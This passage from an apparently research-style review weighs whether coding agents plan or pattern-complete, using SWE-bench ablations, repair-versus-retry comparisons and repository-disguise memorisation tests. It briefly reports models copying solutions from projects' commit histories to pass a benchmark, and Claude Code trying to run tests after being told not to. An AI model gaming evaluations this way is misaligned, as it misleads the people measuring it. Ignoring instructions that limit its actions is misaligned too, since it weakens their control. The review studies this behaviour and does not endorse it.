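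Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones, although such signals appeared about equally often in both. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in failed runs they counted only responses that came before the point of no return. Successful runs have no such point, so responses counted throughout. In failed runs, the point of no return typically came at about step 12 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16, so many of these agents had little or nothing to respond to before the cutoff.

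### Early mistakes

Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, but the decisive error came early, at a median of step 7. The most common cause, in 31% of failed runs, was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its surroundings.

In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. GPT-5 treated the command as successful and wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. It detected the mistake at step 23, when git reported that there was no repository there.

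This run does not fit either reading well. GPT-5 kept working towards a finished site for sixteen steps without seeing an error it could react to. That is hard to describe as a series of responses to the last output, although GPT-5 could have been following a familiar routine for building websites. But everything it did depended on being in the right directory, which it did not check. A planner that valued information properly would have checked with a single short command.

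Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different kind of mistake when it had to create a shared directory. It tried to use sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and learned that sudo wasn't installed. It then sent two commands, with the second set to run only if the first succeeded. The first created the directory, and the second used sudo and failed. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory and built it somewhere else, although the second command's error could only have appeared if the directory already existed. The agent revised its hypothesis and plan after the failure, but it drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

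Comparing agents on the same task also suggests that failures begin well before they become obvious. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified from Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with each of those models and with GLM-5. They classified every action into one of nine types and recorded its effect, such as whether an edit survived to the end. They then lined up failed runs with successful runs on the same task. When a failed run diverged from a successful one over which function to work on, the divergence typically came about 20 steps before the failed run ended.

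Their clearest warning sign within a single run was a search loop, which they define as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. Search loops appeared in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. They also appeared in 68% of runs on hard tasks and 34% on easy ones, so difficulty probably explains some of the gap between failed and successful runs. A search loop might mean the agent was stuck, or that it was sensibly reading a large codebase before editing it.

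Agents sometimes fail even after finding the right file. On the 12 small tasks that all 19 agents failed, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the best agent had located the correct file every time and edited it in ten cases. In one task, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution on certain screens and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone reloaded the figure. The human fix was three lines that restored the original value before saving. The agent identified the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that handle display.

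The agent's world model was good enough to explain the symptom but not to find the right place for the fix. A planner with a shallow model of the program would make this mistake, but so would an agent that had learned to patch code near where symptoms appear.

### What the traces leave open

The agents were instructed to do many of the things that look most like planning. SWE-agent's prompt sets out the usual repair workflow and includes an instruction to consider edge cases. The OpenHands prompt also covers revising hypotheses, with an instruction to step back and reflect on "5-7 different possible sources of the problem". An agent that lists rival explanations when it gets stuck may just be following its prompt.

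The prompt can't explain all of an agent's behavior, however. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, with about 350 characters of instructions, and in OpenHands, with 5,602. The model wrote more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands, but it did about the same amount of validation in both (18 and 20 actions per run). Much of the agent's way of working evidently comes from the model. Experiments that delete or alter the instructed plan test this more directly.

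If the routine comes from the model, it probably comes from training, which can reinforce the usual sequence of steps just as a prompt can specify it. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that Devstral searches and tests so much in OpenHands because its developers trained it in that harness. Agents also have recognisable styles. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each configuration's behaviour in eight numbers, such as how much it reads and how often it switches between kinds of action, leaving out success rates and tool names. With these numbers, they could match a configuration's work across two sets of repositories 85% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing, though the mix of tasks may have helped. They warn against treating such profiles as evidence about internal reasoning. Stable habits fit the pattern-completion reading well, but they don't rule out planning, since human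 programmers have habits and also plan.

A trajectory also leaves out the reasons for each choice, including the choice to stop. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) acknowledge this about their own data, 408 recorded runs in which an agent explored repositories without changing them.

Even so, some of the agents' behavior fits the pattern-completion reading much less well than the other. Repairs that are right the first time and never tested are the hardest to explain as pattern completion. According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, an agent that ran the Doubao model in the Trae harness solved 78.5% of SWE-bench Verified while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. If their rules for classifying steps caught all its tests, testing can't explain how it foresaw which changes would work. The agent could still have relied on memory of the benchmark's well-known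 projects. Quick recoveries are also hard to explain as pattern completion when the agent changes its diagnosis and not just its patch, but the published figures don't separate these from recoveries where only the patch changed.

The evidence that is hardest to explain as planning is the reproduction tests that the agent doesn't run until after it has edited the code, the long series of repairs aimed at the wrong cause, and the 183 failed replacements. Defenders of the planning interpretation can reply that people also cling to bad diagnoses, that Devstral is a small model from 2025, and that Carlsmith requires a system to plan only some of the time. These replies are fair, but the last one makes their claim much weaker. To find out which steps an agent planned, researchers would need to know what it expected before it acted. The trajectory would look the same whether Devstral expected its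 hundredth replacement to work, and so was planning with very bad forecasts, or had no expectation and wasn't planning.

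## Experiments that remove the plan, the harness or the feedback

A trajectory records what an agent did with its instructions, tools and tests all in place. To find out how much each contributed, researchers remove or change one and rerun the agent on the same bugs.

### Changing the instructed plan

Liu and colleagues varied the repair plan in SWE-agent's prompt. They collected 21,120 runs by four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight versions of the plan, mostly on SWE-bench Verified. The standard version has four phases: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation.

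They score how closely a run follows its plan by combining three numbers. Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run at all. Order compliance looks at the step where each phase first appears. It is the size of the largest group of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it drops below 1 when an agent does something the plan doesn't mention, such as running the project's existing tests. The overall score is the geometric mean:

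plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × fidelity)^(1/3)

One of the failed SWE-agent runs began with four steps on a reproduction script, before the agent had looked at any code. All four phases appeared, so phase compliance is 1. Navigation first appeared at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Reproduction, patching and validation appeared in the planned order, so order compliance is 3/4. If no step fell outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. The successful nanops.py run scores 1. The failed run that patched the code at step 4 and submitted without a test had only two of the four phases, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

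The score measures how closely an agent follows the plan it was given. A fixed routine that happened to match the plan would score 1 on every bug, while an agent that planned but skipped a pointless phase would score lower. Evidence about planning therefore has to come from how the agents' behaviour changes between versions of the plan.

| Version of the plan | What the agents did | Success rate |
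|---|---|---|
| Standard | Devstral followed the phases in order but also ran existing tests; GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction; DeepSeek-R1 complied least | Baseline |
| No plan | Devstral and GPT-5 mini kept most of the workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Slightly lower for Devstral and GPT-5 mini, much lower for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Devstral and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway | Lower for all four |
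| Validation left out | DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation without a plan, changed little | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Devstral complied; GPT-5 mini skipped or reordered some phases; DeepSeek-V3 struggled to fit the new phases in | Slightly lower for Devstral and GPT-5 mini, lower still for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Closing summary added | Little change, except in DeepSeek-R1 | Little change, except in DeepSeek-R1 |
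| Patch before reproduction | Devstral still reproduced first; DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching | Moderately lower for Devstral and GPT-5 mini, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more | Higher for all four |

DeepSeek-R1's results are poor evidence about planning. The model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan omitted the reproduction phase, and in 413 runs when the plan only added a closing summary. These errors had little to do with how the model chose its repairs.

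Liu and colleagues found that agents generally did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. One reason may be that the models partly followed the incomplete plan. Devstral and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left reproduction out, so the plan seems to have suppressed a useful habit. The reminders helped by keeping agents from drifting into unrelated directories and bringing them back to the repair. A written plan therefore does guide these agents, which is what Carlsmith would want to know about an agent's to-do list. But SWE-agent's programmers wrote this plan, so the agents were following a plan rather than choosing one. The gain from reminders also suggests that the models didn't fully supply the coherence that Carlsmith requires.

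Liu and colleagues describe the workflows as internalised because agents go through the phases even when nobody asks them to. With no plan, most of Devstral's runs still went through all four phases in the usual order. The clearest evidence comes from the version that told agents to patch before reproducing. Under the labelling rules, a new test counts as reproduction if it is written before the first code edit and as validation if it is written afterwards. Phase compliance averaged 0.99 in Devstral's successful runs, so nearly all of them must have included a test written before the patch. Order compliance averaged 0.75, which is exactly the score for a run that keeps the usual order.

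Departing from a plan can be sensible. Liu and colleagues agree that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial, and they interpret cases like Devstral's as agents choosing a workflow that works over a poor instruction. But an adaptive departure should vary with the bug and should help, whereas Devstral's hardly varied and its success rate fell. GPT-5 mini is a better example of adaptive departure. It tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs, where the report often gave the location, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its failed runs were also slightly more compliant than its successful ones, which is consistent with hard bugs prompting more careful work, but that difference could easily be chance.

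A harder test comes from bugs where the standard plan got in the way. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Much of this was luck, and after allowing for variation between runs, 4 to 16 such bugs per model remained. In these cases, the plan told the model to reproduce the bug, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test, and it then patched and retested over and over without success. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. A planner would eventually have suspected the test. Here a departure would have paid off and the agents didn't make it. (The correct patches might also have come from memory, as Liu and colleagues point out.)

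Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose makers chose projects with licences that should keep them out of most training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models went back and forth between navigating and patching without reaching validation, and agents tended to give up early on reproduction tests and check their patches with the project's existing tests. That might be good judgement when new tests are hard to write. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tasks are both harder and less contaminated, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also covers only 31 tasks, which they picked because at least one of the models had solved them under the standard plan.

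None of these results reveals how the agent decides what to put in the patch, which is where foresight would matter most.

### Removing parts of the harness

Agentless, a fixed pipeline that Xia, Deng and colleagues built in 2024, gives the model no choice over the order of work. The model narrows the search from files to functions to lines, then writes a batch of candidate patches, and the pipeline chooses among them with tests and a vote. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32% of the 300-task subset of SWE-bench, more than the open-source agents of the time.

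So in 2024, letting a model choose its own next step did little to improve results on this kind of task. That could be because the models chose badly, or because bug reports like these nearly always call for the same steps. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that Agentless removed both the agent loop and the repeated use of test results, so its score can't show the effect of removing either one alone.

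Fan and colleagues avoided this problem in September 2026 by keeping the loop fixed and changing one part of the harness at a time. When they removed the stored to-do list, Nemotron-3 30B, the weakest of their four models, fell from 25.2% to 13.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Its median run shrank from 40 turns to 5, and the share of its runs that ended before it had edited anything rose from 28% to 69%. Nemotron-3 550B went from 65.8% to 67.8% and Mistral Medium 3.5 from 68.6% to 69.0%, differences too small to mean much. Both of these stronger models worked for longer without the list, mostly rechecking patches they had already made.

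Apparently, weak models need the list to keep working, while strong models need it mainly to stop at the right point. If strong agents have foresight, it doesn't depend on this part of the harness. But the experiment removed only the stored plan, and a model can still plan in its reasoning without it.

Fan and colleagues also removed the special tools for reading, searching and editing files, so the models had to use a shell instead. Nemotron-3 30B fell to 10.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Much like the rewired thermostat, it kept calling tools that no longer existed, and on Terminal-Bench 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls. Nemotron-3 550B gained 3.6 percentage points at about half the cost, and it combined several operations in a single command. Mistral Medium 3.5 fell to 45.4%, and a third of its runs ended before it made any edit. It improved by 6.7 percentage points on Terminal-Bench,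 where it already did most of its work through the shell. Two models with nearly the same score in one harness can thus react very differently when they lose their usual actions, and only one of these two found another way to do the same work.

Shortening the agent's history had the largest effect. With room for only 32,000 tokens and no method for shortening the history, Nemotron-3 550B resolved 6.4% of SWE-bench Verified, because most runs ran out of space. Each of the four shortening methods raised the score above 50%. Fan and colleagues found that these methods made runs longer without much changing the order or mix of the agent's work, so they seem to help the agent work for longer rather than plan further ahead.

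The same model can score differently even in two working harnesses. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B resolved 80.9% of a set of fresh tasks in SWE-agent and 75.2% in mini-SWE-agent. On tasks from new repositories, it resolved 69.2% and 67.3%. SWE-agent's runs cost 2.6 times as much. Two thirds of that cost came after the agent's tests had first passed, and the extra work corrected 24 faulty patches and broke only 3 correct ones. An agent that only reacted to failures would have had no reason to continue after its tests passed, although the harness clearly influenced how often the model did so.

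### Repair against fresh attempts

On the pattern-completion reading, much of an agent's apparent foresight comes from test results. One way to measure the value of these results is to compare an agent that reads them with one that retries without them.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task, each with a 0.2 chance of passing and no knowledge of earlier attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so at least one passes about 67% of the time. If an agent that reads its test failures also gets a passing patch within five attempts 67% of the time, it has gained nothing from reading them.

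This calculation assumes that every bug has the same 0.2 chance of being fixed. If a fifth of the bugs are fixed on every attempt and the rest never are, the average is still 0.2 but retrying adds nothing. Real tasks fall somewhere in between. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and a single attempt succeeded 67.6% of the time on average. If every task had that same chance, five fresh attempts would have solved 99.6% of them, but they solved 82.0%. The right baseline for a repair loop is therefore the measured success of fresh attempts on the same tasks.

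Early repair loops often looked weak by that standard. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with drawing fresh samples from the same models. Repair was not always better for the same number of samples, especially when that number was small.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared three ways of retrying when a small coding model failed to write a correct function. The model got up to eight more tries. In the fresh-attempt condition, it saw only the original task. In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. In the feedback condition, it saw the task and the failed program, along with the failing input, the expected value and the value the program had returned. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had a success rate of 74.9% with fresh attempts and 68.8% in each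 of the other two conditions. At 7 billion parameters, the success rates were about the same in all three. Fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every model size.

Verma thus found no detectable benefit from the test output over the placebo, and models did worse when they saw the failed program. Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which models repeat the pattern in front of them. Models shown their own code produced a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. If Verma had compared feedback with no retry at all, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have appeared to gain 12.2 percentage points from feedback.

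Larger models behave differently. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four of them five attempts at each of 40 tasks from the benchmark HumanEval Pro, in which one function has to build on another. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within five attempts.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
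| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The last column overstates the models' ability, because the failed tests and their expected outputs came from the set used for grading. The middle column is more informative about planning. A notice that the code failed doesn't suggest any particular fix, and the same kind of notice made Verma's small models worse. Sonnet had to work out from its own code what could be wrong, or which other reading of the task to try. A planner does something similar when one observation lowers its confidence in a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that Sonnet avoided repeating its old answers because it could see them. It never resubmitted unchanged code, whereas Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in 48% of its revisions. The comparison held the number of attempts equal, but not the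 cost.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with whole agent runs by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When the agent read a summary of its last attempt and learned whether it had passed, it solved 87.1% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 82.0% for five fresh attempts. All three models did better this way. When no tests were available, revising did worse than starting again. The last of five revisions succeeded 69.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the fresh attempt that the model judged best out of five. These comparisons also matched the number of attempts, not the number of tokens, and the agent could still run commands during the fresh attempts.

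Lin and colleagues went further and told Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, OpenCode, not to run any tests or project code. They also left out the software that the projects needed to run. On 100 tasks from the smaller SWE-bench subset, Claude Code resolved 63% without tests and 64% with them. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it resolved 64% without tests and 67% with them. Codex resolved 74% without tests and 73% with them on the first set, and 73% and 75% on the second. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests anyway, so the researchers blocked the commands in one comparison, and it still resolved 63% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. With samples of this size, a real difference of a few percentage points could go undetected.

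Claude Code and Codex fixed almost as many bugs without tests as with them. This is strong evidence that the agents' apparent foresight does not come from test results, at least on familiar Python bugs. In more than half of the cases, both agents made a single edit and did not revise it.

The model could have predicted that the edit would work, or it could have remembered the fix. Lin and colleagues argue against rote recall, because Codex wrote identical patches with and without tests only 1% of the time, and Claude Code 24%. But a model could remember which function to change and roughly how, and still write the patch differently each time. Lin and colleagues also note that OpenCode did about as well without tests as with them, even though its model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out. This is weak evidence because the bugs and fixes were public long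 before anyone selected them for the benchmark, and OpenCode resolved only about 10% of the tasks in either condition.

Tests helped so little partly because agents chose poor ones. Among failed runs in which the agent tested its patch, at least one of those tests passed in 81% of Claude Code's runs and all of Codex's. Better tests helped more. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one model to write tests and another to revise patches against them, which raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 68.3% to 72.6%. The rate was 77.6% when the benchmark's own tests provided the feedback. *ExecCritic* did not compare revision with fresh attempts, so part of either gain may come from simply trying again.

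### A verifier outside the model

These results bear on an argument that Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues made in 2024 in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that a language model does not plan by itself, even inside a system that produces good plans. The model spends about the same computation on each token however hard the problem is, which doesn't look like search. On formal planning problems, its plans often fail, and they fail more often when researchers give the objects and actions unfamiliar names. It is also poor at checking its own plans. They therefore propose that the model suggest candidate plans and that external verifiers test them and send back criticisms. The system accepts only a plan that passes, so any guarantee that the plan works comes from the verifiers.

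The argument, applied to coding agents, would be that the model proposes patches while Python and the test suite do the planning. Some of the evidence fits. Wang and colleagues' agents gained little from revising their work without tests, and more when they learned whether each attempt had passed. However, the verifier in Kambhampati's scheme is sound, whereas the tests that agents write for themselves regularly pass bad patches. And when Lin and colleagues removed the verifier, commercial agents performed only slightly worse. If the tests had been doing the planning, removing them should have made the agents much worse. The point about computation per token is also weaker for models that reason at length before they act, because they can spend more tokens on harder problems.

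Defenders of the planning reading can accept Kambhampati's division of labour and reply more generally that the planning condition applies to the whole system, whatever its parts do. Fu and colleagues describe a similar division, in which the model proposes procedures and the harness executes them. AlphaGo also has a similar structure, with networks that suggest and rate moves and a search procedure that explores their consequences, and Carlsmith counts it as a planner.

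AlphaGo tries out moves on an imaginary board before it plays one. Whether a coding agent does something comparable when it runs a test depends on which outcome matters. The agent usually works on a copy of the project. If what matters is how the software will behave for its users, running a patch on the copy is a way to predict that, and the copy serves as a world model. But if what matters is a passing test on the copy, the agent has no separate model to consult, and its apparent planning is trial and error in the environment itself.

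The reply would also make planners of very simple systems. If the copy counts as a world model, a program that generates patches blindly and keeps the first to pass would be a crude planner, as would the five blind attempts in the calculation above. Carlsmith may be able to accept that, since his condition doesn't require a clever search. But such a system has foresight only where it can easily try an action, see the result and undo it. It could try a change to a date parser many times before committing to it, but it couldn't do the same with most of the actions that worry people about power-seeking AI.

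## Experiments that disguise the code or replace the tasks

Claude Code and Codex fixed familiar Python bugs about as well without running tests as with them, so they either foresaw which edits would work or remembered something about the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit published in February, shows that memory is a real possibility. The audit found flawed tests and contamination, which are both reasons to distrust scores on SWE-bench Verified, but only contamination concerns what models remember.

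### What models remember

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, a figure that applies to this hard subset and not to the whole benchmark. One task was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Flaws like this lower scores but don't show how an agent finds its fixes.

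To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, written by human programmers, and had 15 turns to draw out details. All three models reproduced the reference fix or specifics of the problem text for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a pattern that validates usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a code comment word for word. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered.

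Chen and colleagues tested four other models by showing each one a task's ID and a few pieces of the bug report, without the repository. Human experts then judged whether the answers contained details that the model had not been given. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. Some of the apparent memory may be good guesswork, because a bug report often hints at which file contains the bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files from outside it.

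Reciting a fix when questioned is different from using it in a repair. OpenAI's clearest example of a model using remembered code in a repair is a Django task. The tests need a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, noted that the code it was given might be older, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It solved this task and 30 others that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

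GPT-5.2 relied on memory here, but the episode fits well with the view that it was planning. The model used a remembered fact to predict what an edit would achieve, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't restrict where a world model comes from. Memory undermines the case for planning when a model recalls the fix itself, because it can then write the code without predicting anything.

### Disguising the repository

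Chen and colleagues' main experiment, SchrodingerRepo, combines four transformations that leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

One rewords the bug report. A language model paraphrases it, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.

Another experiment puts a translator between the agent and the real repository to swap the names of files, modules, classes and functions in both directions. If the agent asks to open a file by its false name, the translator opens the real one and shows its contents with false names. The same word always gets the same substitute, and the translator also converts the bug report, so the agent can still search the code for names in the report. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries don't change.

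The remaining two alter the code itself. One shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, as far as their dependencies allow. The other has a language model rewrite the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves identically. After each change, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything that used to work still did. To save computation, they applied both changes only to the code that the reference fix touches, so changes across the whole repository might have had larger effects.

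The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, and each task appeared under three different disguises. The table gives the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Version of the task | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
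| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory, and its score fell from 56.7% to 42.3% under the full disguise. The four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, with the largest fall on these tasks, where memory could help most.

Replacing names caused most of the fall in scores, including all of it for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and nearly all of it for GPT 5.1. Rewriting the code near the bug lowered scores by at most 2.8 points, even though a patch recalled line by line would no longer fit the rewritten code. This suggests that memory mainly helps agents find the right place to edit and helps less with the text of the fix. The extra actions agents took under the full disguise also support this. GPT-5.4-mini used 81.6% of them, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash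 83.6%, to explore by moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running short snippets to see how the code behaves. The rest were editing and testing.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in Django. Django automatically creates a display method for certain fields, and it was overwriting methods of the same name that users had written. In the original repository, the agent took 37 actions. It searched for the method's name in the directory where Django keeps its database models, found the line that installs the method, and added a check for an existing one.

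In the disguised repository, that directory was called storage_engine/object_models, and the display method had become a "render label" method. The agent listed the files, searched both source code and tests, and found the code that generates the method. It then read the surrounding logic, tests and configuration files and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

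So the agent didn't need Django's names to repair the code. It could still have recognised the project from its structure after reading enough of it, and the repair is fairly obvious to anyone who has found the right line. Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a long search succeeds.

### The control on newer tasks

To check that the disguise doesn't simply make code harder to read, Chen and colleagues also applied it in full to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The tasks came from the March 2026 edition of a leaderboard built on *SWE-rebench* (2025), an automated pipeline that collects fresh tasks from many projects to limit contamination. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 17.27% of them with the original names and the same share with the disguise.

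That percentage represents only 19 solved tasks in each condition, for one small model. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by about 24% of its original value. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have meant four or five fewer fixes, which chance could easily offset in a sample of this size.

The number of actions is better evidence because it draws on all 110 tasks, not just the solved ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 11.3 actions to 19.8, or 76%. On the newer tasks, the average rose from 15.8 to 17.1, or 8%. If false names mainly made the code harder to read, they should have slowed the agent by a similar amount on both sets. Familiarity seems to have reduced the agent's need to search on the old tasks, and to have done so much less on the new ones. Chen and colleagues also found that the disguise added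 more work in long-established, widely used projects. Running a stronger model on several hundred new tasks would provide a much more convincing control.

### Searching without the familiar names

The fall in scores supports the pattern-completion reading, because the disguise did not change what any edit would do. But both agents kept most of their original scores, DeepSeek-v4-Flash 92% and GPT-5.4-mini 76%. DeepSeek-v4-Flash also explored much more, averaging 100 actions under the disguise, up from 46. In nearly a third of the extra actions, it ran short snippets to learn how the code behaved, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched. The same difference appeared when Chen and colleagues had the two models answer 144 questions about three other repositories. Under the disguise, DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 43% more actions and lost about half a point out of 100, while GPT-5.4-mini took 18%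 more and lost 4.6 points.

A planner should behave like DeepSeek-v4-Flash, because information is more useful to a planner when it is less sure where the fault lies. The experiment's limit of 250 actions, which the disguised Django run nearly reached, may also explain some of the remaining loss.

Someone who thinks agents complete patterns rather than plan can offer a simpler explanation, that a search which finds nothing familiar triggers another search. This routine would also produce longer runs in a disguised repository, and it would often end at the right file. An agent that plans should differ from this routine by using what it reads to make decisions.

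In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report evidence on this point that is less favourable to planning. They first counted the files that agents open in the ordinary benchmark. GPT-5 inspected only one file in more than half of the tasks it solved. The researchers then altered the repositories so that one file would no longer be enough, again without changing what the programs did. They routed imports through a chain of four intermediate files, renamed the file that contained the bug, planted near-copies of it nearby, and moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

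Across eight models, the average resolve rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest drop in resolve rate, from 75.2% to 63.2%. These drops are hard to attribute to memory, because decoy files and long import chains make the work harder for anyone, and Li and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on new tasks.

Li and colleagues' more useful result comes from harder exercises they built from the altered repositories, such as restoring a missing link in an import chain. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 read more files in these exercises than in ordinary bug fixing, but after each look they were more likely to look again and less likely to make an edit. Li and colleagues call this exploration drift. Both models improved greatly when given a short description of how the files fitted together. GPT-5's success at restoring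 import chains, for example, rose from 11% to 82%.

That description also explained the trick behind the exercise, so it gave away part of the answer. Li and colleagues' other remedy avoided this problem by telling the agent to explore the repository and write its own summary before starting on the solution. All four models that they tried this with did better. The agents could evidently form a usable picture of the repository, but didn't reliably do so unless the harness made it a separate stage. This resembles Carlsmith's distinction between having a capacity to plan and having that capacity drive behaviour.

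Even on a well-known project, a model has to learn a good deal of what it needs during the run. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 528 questions about ten of the projects in SWE-bench, such as where a certain function gets called and how data flows through it. Four models answered them once without the repository and once with the code but not its comments or documentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.50 from memory and 0.86 with the code. Restoring the documentation added less than 0.01. The 0.50 probably overstates what the models remembered, because a plausible general answer can earn partial credit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest score from memory, 0.44, and the highest from reading code, 0.89.

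### Tasks with less to remember

Researchers can write or collect new tasks instead of disguising old ones. SWE-bench Pro was for a while the main alternative to SWE-bench Verified. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks in February 2026, it found some contamination, but less often and in milder forms than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix.

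Models score lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 53.4% of SWE-bench Pro, and that the stronger Claude Mythos Preview resolved 93.9% and 77.8%. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro also require larger changes across more files, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of memory. Anthropic tried to measure that effect separately by having a model estimate the probability that each patch was memorised, then removing the suspect problems. According to *SWE-bench*, a web page that summarises the analysis, contamination did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models. This result does not establish how much memory contributed to the scores of all these models.

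SWE-bench Pro had serious problems too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use it. Over eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. A score that high is hard to reconcile with so many broken tasks unless the model did some guessing, remembering or copying. OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. A model that passed every sound task and every task in that 9.4% would score 75.3%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite some other fault, such as tests that check for things the description leaves out.

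*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that some tests need class names exactly as the original programmers wrote them, so a model must either guess the names or have memorised the code. A good programmer can sometimes infer a missing name from a project's conventions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. High scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that agents can solve tasks without having memorised the code.

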